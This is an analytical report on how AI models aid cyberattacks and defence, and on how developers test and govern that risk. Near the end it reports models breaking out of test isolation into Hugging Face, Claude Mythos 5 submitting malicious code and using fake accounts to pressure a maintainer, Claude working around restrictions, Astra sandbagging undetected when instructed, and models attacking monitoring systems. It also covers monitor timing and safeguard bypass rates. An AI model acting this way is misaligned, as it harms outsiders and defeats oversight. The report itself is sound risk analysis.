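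The most informative experiment so far is reported in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). It sorted 40 people into pairs with similar experience in penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to examine the same simulated network, and experts scored the severity of each flaw that participants demonstrated.

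People with the model averaged 65.95 points, compared with 26.75 for people without it, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model found flaws in the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. This is strong evidence of uplift, even though the model isn't among the most capable. Still, the highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

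The model also made people less careful. Fifteen of the 20 who used it tested machines they had no permission to touch, compared with two of the others. An attacker wouldn't care about permission, but each unnecessary action on a real network gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone with the same model and time limit. It scored 76 points, more than the average of either group, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one system where it found many flaws but no way further in. One participant who reached the same dead end told the model to switch to another system, and got through.

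## What recorded misuse shows, and whether defenders gain as much

Attackers don't publish trials of their methods, so most evidence of how they use language models comes from the companies that catch them. Since August 2025, Anthropic and Google have described criminals, spies and activists who used models to write software and operate other programs in real attacks. Judging from these cases, a model can almost certainly do much of an attacker's work. It is much less clear how many of the attacks depended on a model, or whether defenders have gained as much from the same skills.

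### Extortion and fraudulent jobs

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand. Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can now have the impact of a criminal team, but it doesn't report how much victims paid, if anything, so the financial harm is unknown.

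In another case from August, North Korean operatives used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies and then to do the work, in a scheme intended to fund the country's weapons programmes. About 61% of their activity was building the parts of websites and apps that users see, and another 26% was general programming. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without the model. The code was harmless, so a safeguard that looks for malicious programs would not have stopped them. A benchmark of ordinary programming such as SWE-bench tests something closer to the skill they needed than any hacking test does.

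### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

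People chose the targets, decided when to go from exploring a system to attacking it, approved the use of stolen passwords, and chose which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. The person's share of the working time was therefore at most about 14% in either example, which fits Anthropic's estimate.

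However, Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much of the skill it supplied. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work or important discoveries that turned out to be public information. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Someone who spends ten minutes recognising a false result may supply the judgment the whole operation depends on, as the experienced researchers did in Epoch AI's trials.

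If staff time was the group's main limit, having its staff do only 10% to 20% of the work would let it run five to ten times as many operations. But most of the attempts apparently failed, and the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. The campaign is therefore stronger evidence for models speeding up attacks than for models making new kinds of attack possible.

Outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure, because Anthropic inferred it from the speed and volume of requests in its own records. The November report also doesn't name the victims or include technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own systems. When Anthropic published a later misuse report, The National (2026) quoted an anonymous X user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". That objection is fair for the November report but weaker for the later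 one, which includes technical traces for several cases.

### Cases from 2026

That later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them involved a lot of programming or tool use:

| Attacker | Reported outcome | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Group linked to Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted, mail stolen from at least eight, and over 300,000 identity records taken from a North African government agency | Mainly refined the agents' instructions |
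| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | More than a terabyte of data taken from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers taken from another company | Set general goals |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted, with student and citizen records stolen | Developed the system and took part in the break-ins |
| One French-speaking activist | About 140,000 records taken, including people's political opinions | Chose targets and directed the agents |

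The cases only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop summarises the findings in a similar way, saying that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. But one of the Chinese-speaking operators had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and the Russian-speaking group appears to belong to an experienced state service. The activist comes closest to what Anthropic describes, but someone who works alone isn't necessarily unskilled.

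Google's reports show a similar range. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how attackers became more productive in late 2025 by using AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malicious software. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had, for the first time, identified an attacker with an exploit it believes AI helped to develop for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

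In February, the *International AI Safety Report* left open whether AI has made attacks worse overall. Google's case doesn't settle the question, because the large attack may never have happened.

### New abilities and saved time

A model gives an attacker a new ability if the attacker couldn't have done the work without it, even with more time. The clearest examples are the North Korean workers and the people with few technical skills who, according to Anthropic's August 2025 report, developed ransomware that would once have required years of training. The two state-linked espionage groups probably saved time instead, since such groups already had skilled staff and had carried out similar operations before.

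Other cases are harder to classify. The extortionist of August 2025 may have known how to do each part of the work but lacked the time to do it against 17 organisations in a month. Google's attacker might have been able to write the exploit without AI. Nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether AI supplied the skill or only saved time, because a skilled person in a hurry and a beginner with a good model can produce the same program.

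Saving enough time can turn a failed attack into a successful one, so saved time isn't always the smaller gain. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Security staff who need a day to respond to an alert could stop a week-long attack, but they would be too late to stop one this fast.

According to Anthropic, the Russian-linked group used to lose time replacing a spying tool whenever a security product began detecting it. AI agents then took over this work, so each detection delayed the group much less. Anthropic adds that attackers can "at least in theory" work around detections faster than defenders develop them, but this isn't yet established.

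### What detected cases can show

Anthropic selected the September cases because they were notable and novel. They "aren't typical misuse", as WDBO also quotes. Their share of all misuse is therefore unknown, as is the share of attackers who resemble those involved.

A larger set of cases reduces this problem but does not remove it. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the most common use was making offensive tools such as malicious software, which 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, had done. Programming thus seems central to the misuse that Anthropic catches. But Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, which may recognise malicious code more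 easily than an innocent-looking request that forms part of an attack.

Suppose 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use a model, and the developer catches 80 of the careless attackers and 20 of the careful ones. Careless attackers would then make up 80% of those detected but only half of the total. A report on the detected cases would make attackers look less skilled than they are. If the developer improved its detection, the number of cases would rise even if misuse stayed constant.

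Each developer also sees only what happens on its own service, so it has no record of what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Other attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, so their requests appear to come from the keys' owners. The French-speaking activist did this for a month, and several ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys.

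Google has access to partly different evidence. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines information from Google's own model, Gemini, with the work of its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Such investigators can come across an attack whichever model the attacker used. However, they see only victims who notice a break-in and ask for help, and often have to infer from the traces whether AI was involved.

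None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Safeguards may explain this, as Anthropic suggests, but the absence of such cases is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. The company had offered a model of that class to the public only since June, near the end of the period the report covers, and the report would not include attackers who successfully disguised their activity.

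A well-documented case proves that a kind of misuse is possible, and the number of cases sets a minimum for how often it happens. Uplift is much harder to establish. Anthropic defines it as how much more harm AI caused than would have happened without it, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of each operation. These judgments are informed estimates, because Anthropic has no similar attackers working without AI to compare against. Yu and colleagues' experiment with 20 matched pairs measured the difference directly, but only for a single simulated network.

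### Project Glasswing's findings and fixes

The main public test of whether defenders gain as much as attackers is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

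Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser is the best example of finding and fixing flaws together. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla controls the code, employs people to repair it and can send the repaired version to users.

By contrast, in Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws by 22 May and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those it rated serious. They judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had a fix.

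Those 75 fixes came early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic expected that it had missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But it acknowledged that fixing flaws was a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, many maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger of these open-source findings since then. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the following counts:

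| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by the model | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In eight weeks the model reported almost 12,000 more possible flaws, while 15 fixes were added to the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the figure of 217 fixes as the total for the whole project. That is too low, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws and the ledger doesn't cover work partners do on their own software.

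Even for open-source projects, 217 is probably an undercount. In September, VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes, about twice as many as the ledger listed. VulnCheck has also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic's work. The ledger is therefore a poor measure of fixes, but the bottleneck remains. Even if all 442 flaws had a fix, that would be only 1.2% of what the model reported.

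Many of the reports may not be worth fixing. The maintainers of curl, the heavily audited program in which Mythos Preview had earlier found one minor flaw, have assessed 25 of 34 newer reports. They rejected 19 because they weren't security flaws and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings overall are genuine. Curl is only one project, and an unusually clean one, so its results don't refute that figure, but they show that maintainers may receive much worse reports than the average suggests. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

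In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its claims. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but Epoch AI's evidence suggests it has a moderate lead in finding them and a larger one in writing exploits. The objection about secrecy is harder to resolve, because publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would also help attackers.

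VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be this low because defenders repaired flaws before attackers could use them, and it doesn't cover the more than 30,000 reported flaws that are not public.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Finding flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem tried to rule out a whole class of flaws with mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years.

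The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. A small test program, called an entry point, passes each input to part of a library. Ordinary testing can show only that the inputs tried so far cause no crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 entry points, that the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory it shouldn't).

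The proofs apply to compiled code, the form that a processor runs, so a mistake in translating the source code can't invalidate them. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux and cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, so those proofs hold only for the repaired versions.

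For example, a proof about a hypothetical image-opening library might guarantee that its main function never crashes on a 10-megabyte image. The guarantee would not cover a 100-megabyte image, an app that calls a function outside the tested part, or the same library compiled for a different kind of processor, such as the one in most laptops. It would also not show that the library produces the right picture.

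That last limit matters for security because a program can run without errors and still show one customer another customer's records. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs. They break unstated rules about how the software should work, and someone would have to write those rules down before anyone could prove that a program has no logic bugs. They also rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

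Google DeepMind did this for part of the messaging service Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that Signal's main software library keeps several of its protocol's security promises, such as protecting past messages if someone later steals a key. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a program checked automatically. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the promises, and an error there could make a correct proof misleading. Checking those lines is a lot of work, but they are only 0.4% as long as the proof.

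Researchers are also extending proofs to more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on x86, the processor type used in most servers and many personal computers. The work covers one program so far. These projects give defenders an advantage that attackers can't copy, since they have no use for a proof that a flaw doesn't exist. But users benefit only when they install the software that the proof describes.

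### Installing fixes before attackers use the flaws

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, and Anthropic's September report describes criminals who race to attack systems that haven't yet installed a published fix. The outcome depends on how quickly users install the fix and how quickly attackers can write an exploit.

Suppose organisations install a fix at a steady rate and the last one finishes after 60 days. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, half of the organisations are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready, and the average organisation spends 7.5 days at risk. If a model cuts the attackers' time to two days, 97% are still vulnerable and the average rises to 28 days. To bring the average back to 7.5 days, the last organisation would have to finish within about 19 days. Using models to write fixes faster doesn't solve this problem, because the 60 days start only when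 the fix is ready.

Who maintains the software matters as much as speed. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, compared with 75 known fixes for the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic explains that businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview, so for these defenders, having staff to make repairs mattered more than having the best model.

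Software that nobody maintains is the worst case for defenders. A model may be able to write a fix for an abandoned program, but someone still has to test it, distribute it and get users to install it. An old medical device or factory controller may not accept updates. An attacker only needs to find one that is still connected to a network. For such systems, better models help attackers more than defenders unless the owner can replace the equipment or disconnect it.

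### How long a head start lasts

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. In June, it released such a model for general use. Defenders' head start has since depended on Anthropic's new safeguards and on how soon an open-weight model becomes as capable.

If open-weight models lag by the four to seven months that the AI Security Institute estimated, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, counting from the launch of Glasswing on 7 April. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models follow the trend instead of the leading model, they would need about seven months more and would match it between March and June 2027.

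Even the shortest of these delays is much longer than the two weeks it takes on average to fix a serious flaw, so a company like Mozilla can use the time well. But in most open-source projects, judging by the ledger, flaws seem to arrive far faster than volunteers can deal with them. A few extra months would therefore help only if maintainers also got more staff or more reliable fixes to review.

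Waiting also carries a risk. Duplicates on Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in eight weeks, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. If other defenders can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too, and they wouldn't report what they found.

Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital or a volunteer project outside Glasswing can use one without asking permission or sending private code to another company. But an attacker can use the model the day it comes out, while a defender still has to check the findings, write the fixes and wait for users to install them. Large companies that maintain their own software can probably keep up, and some may gain more than attackers do. Volunteer projects and owners of old equipment are likely to fall behind, at least until fixes reach their systems as quickly as models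 find the flaws.

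## What a coding evaluation can support in a safety decision

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows if attackers or defenders will gain more from it. A high coding score is a good reason to test whether the model can carry out attacks, and a successful attack is a good reason to restrict it. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence that a model is safe to release, though companies have relied on them to reach that conclusion.

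### Thresholds for attack ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer serious injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two thresholds for cyber ability:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal |
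| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and have safeguards against misuse before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified adequate ones |

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper study, such as attempts by human experts. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it also assesses the safeguards. OpenAI's top management then makes the final decision.

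Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, which describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in an area such as cyberattacks. Google also sets alert thresholds to catch a model that might reach a level before the next full assessment. Once a model reaches a level for misuse, Google may release it only after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The company bases this judgment partly on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. It can also consider whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards.

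Google requires these safeguards against misuse only for external release, while OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes Google's latest changes but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, paired such levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is mostly about risk reports, including how outsiders should review them, and covers the old levels in an appendix.

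Negative results matter a great deal under such policies. Google considers a model an acceptable risk if it reaches none of the company's capability levels, because it should then lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of the models' own limitations.

### What governments add

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act put some outside pressure on these internal procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit both. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks and three other dangers, and rules for reporting on models, reporting serious incidents and consulting outside experts. OpenAI still bases its risk management on the Preparedness Framework, so the new rules seem to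 add more to its reporting than to its methods of measuring ability.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

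The government's testing framework adds a test that the developer doesn't control. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Outsiders therefore can't tell what evidence would lead the government to delay a model, or whether a coding score would affect that decision.

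### Coding scores as a reason to look further

Companies define their cyber risk thresholds in terms of attacks, so a score on a benchmark such as SWE-bench cannot show that a model has crossed one. Coding scores are more useful at an earlier stage. When Google DeepMind produces a new version of a model, it uses general benchmarks, among other things, to decide whether the version has improved enough to need another full assessment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes an August 2026 warning about GPT-6 Astra to "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" and to expert assessments.

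A faulty benchmark can prevent such a warning. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI stated that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, and that its own deployment decisions depend on accurate measurements. Suppose a company runs its full set of cyber tests only on models that score above 70% on SWE-bench Pro. The engineers in that audit judged 482 of the 731 tasks sound. A model that solved all of these and none of the broken ones would score 66%, so the company would not run the full tests on it. Contamination could instead push a weaker model above the threshold, but then the company would only waste some effort testing it.

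Even an accurate score is a poor guide to how close a model is to a threshold. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't measure how much more capable one is than another, since a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability or the reverse. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025. This doesn't mean they became almost three times as capable, and nobody could have used the 27% score to predict when a model would reach the "High" risk level.

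OpenAI responded sensibly to this uncertainty with a precaution that doesn't require predicting correctly when a model will reach High. In December it began to plan as though each new model could, and in February it released the first model it treated as High for cyber risk.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had not yet shown that the model had this ability, but it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

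The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts watched Astra work but were not allowed to give it ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they had Astra try the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

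Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was less convincing because the software flaws it tests were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one recalled from its training data. OpenAI then built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

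The security company Irregular got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest set of tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because a model that has broken into a well-protected browser once is capable of doing so, even if it fails against other targets under other conditions.

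A success still needs interpretation. One of OpenAI's conditions for Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, while its experts describe success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular's successful challenges covered a wider range, including browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but not at the highest level of protection. OpenAI therefore had to make a judgment and chose the more cautious classification.

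OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, then released Astra on 3 September with limits on its most advanced cyber functions. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it.

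Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, it could no longer justify releasing the model by pointing to its limitations. It had to argue that its safeguards would stop attackers, which is also a claim that something won't happen. In tests designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's other safeguards should make the real chance lower, but the calculation shows why a high refusal rate isn't enough on its own.

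### How little thirty failures prove

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is no higher than 9.5%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 5% when p is 9.5%.

An attacker may be able to try more often than the testers did. If the true success rate is 5% per attempt, testers who make 30 independent attempts have a 21% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 50 has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

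| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

To be 95% confident that 50 attempts would give an attacker at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 2,900 failures in a row. If each attempt took 29 hours, as Astra's first browser attack did, running them one after another would take more than nine years. Testers can run many at once, but they still have to pay for all the computing.

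The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model can always break into 5% of systems and never into the rest, 30 or even 3,000 attempts on a single system will probably all fail. Testers would learn more by trying 30 different systems once each. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can also move on to another system after a failure.

### Why a later attempt might succeed

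A model's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks an ability if the testers didn't get its best work. Safeguards can hide nearly all of an ability from an outside tester with ordinary access. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited with its normal safeguards, and 92% with the settings OpenAI provides to vetted defenders under a programme called Daybreak Blue.

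Refusals can also change which side of a threshold a model falls on. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that the company treats as a warning sign. But Astra had refused many questions, and counting the refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong, so 90% is an upper bound, but it is the safer figure for deciding whether to add safeguards.

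OpenAI tests models that almost never refuse requests, using the most powerful settings and the best scaffolds available. It still regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model could do in real use. One reason for such caution, according to Google DeepMind, is that other people may put much more effort into drawing out an ability than the company did when assessing the risk.

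They also have more time. A test measures a model with the scaffolds available at the time, and a better one may appear a month later, as ARTEMIS did for security testing. A company that runs the model on its own computers can test it again and add safeguards. It can't do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can keep, train further and combine with new software. OpenAI therefore says that testers should try further training on a model if its weights will be public.

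Test results may also be less reliable when a model recognises the test. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested may behave worse in ordinary use, as peralice's small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggested. To hide an ability, a model would have to fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to. This doesn't show that Astra does so on its own initiative, but testers might not notice if it did.

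### Tests that have become too easy

A set of tasks can establish an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model reliably fails. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of METR's tasks in early 2026, so METR could set only a very loose upper limit on the model's time horizon. OpenAI has retired two sets of hacking tests that it used for its High threshold because models now score close to the maximum on them.

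When a model reaches the top of such tests, its developer may have to rely on people's judgment instead. This happened with Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's tests for automated research, so the company surveyed 16 of its own researchers on whether the model could fully replace an entry-level colleague who works remotely. They answered no. The researchers knew the work well, but they were judging their employer's product, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey.

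Harder tests that include human completion times are expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work and, by a 2026 estimate, cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. These tasks could still be too easy, since METR's November results put GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at about 40 hours. Astra would probably complete more than half of them, which would again leave its upper limit uncertain.

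An evaluation in which a model searches real software for unknown flaws doesn't need human timings, and the model can't have memorised the answer. Success is therefore especially convincing, as in Astra's browser attack. But a failure is hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether the software contained a flaw that a stronger attacker could have found.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

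Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions, was low. In October, METR published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

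METR found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk. Anthropic also showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. Someone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

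A safety conclusion based on models' limited ability becomes outdated as models improve. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 2.6-fold in five months, so a judgment about July's models is weak evidence about December's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced a new model less than three weeks after METR's review appeared. Evidence that a safeguard works can stay valid for longer, but only until a model or an attacker finds a way around the safeguard.

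The review also doesn't show that the risk of misuse was low. A model that can't cause a catastrophe alone may still do the part of an attack that the person using it couldn't. That person can choose the target, provide access and correct the model's mistakes, so misuse could become dangerous at a lower level of model ability than misalignment.

### When a test reaches real systems

To find out what a determined attacker could do with a model, testers may need to switch off its safeguards and give it realistic access. In 2026 several models used such access to act on systems outside the test. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards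 were off. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports similar incidents, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

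The break-in at Hugging Face also happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of their abilities. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, but they got past the controls meant to isolate them. The tests that all three organisations ran to measure risk also exposed outsiders to some of it.

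Cutting off the internet reduces this danger but makes the result less informative, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. Astra had no success against fully protected targets when Irregular tested it without public internet access, but it did succeed against such targets when OpenAI's experts gave it web access. The two groups also used different targets and set-ups, so internet access may not explain the difference. Still, a model that fails offline might succeed online.

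Monitoring lets testers keep their tests more realistic. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor tests in which its more capable models use tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and they should pause the test if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the suspicious activity is detected. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, so a team with a fixed computing budget could make about 17% fewer attempts, which makes any negative result weaker evidence.

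Another compromise is to build decoys that look like real systems. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face incident, using very hard tasks that a model might try to avoid by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The decoys kept outsiders safe, but a model might have left them alone because it recognised them as decoys. The AI Security Institute faced the same difficulty when it replayed its July scenario. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also more often described the scenario as a test.
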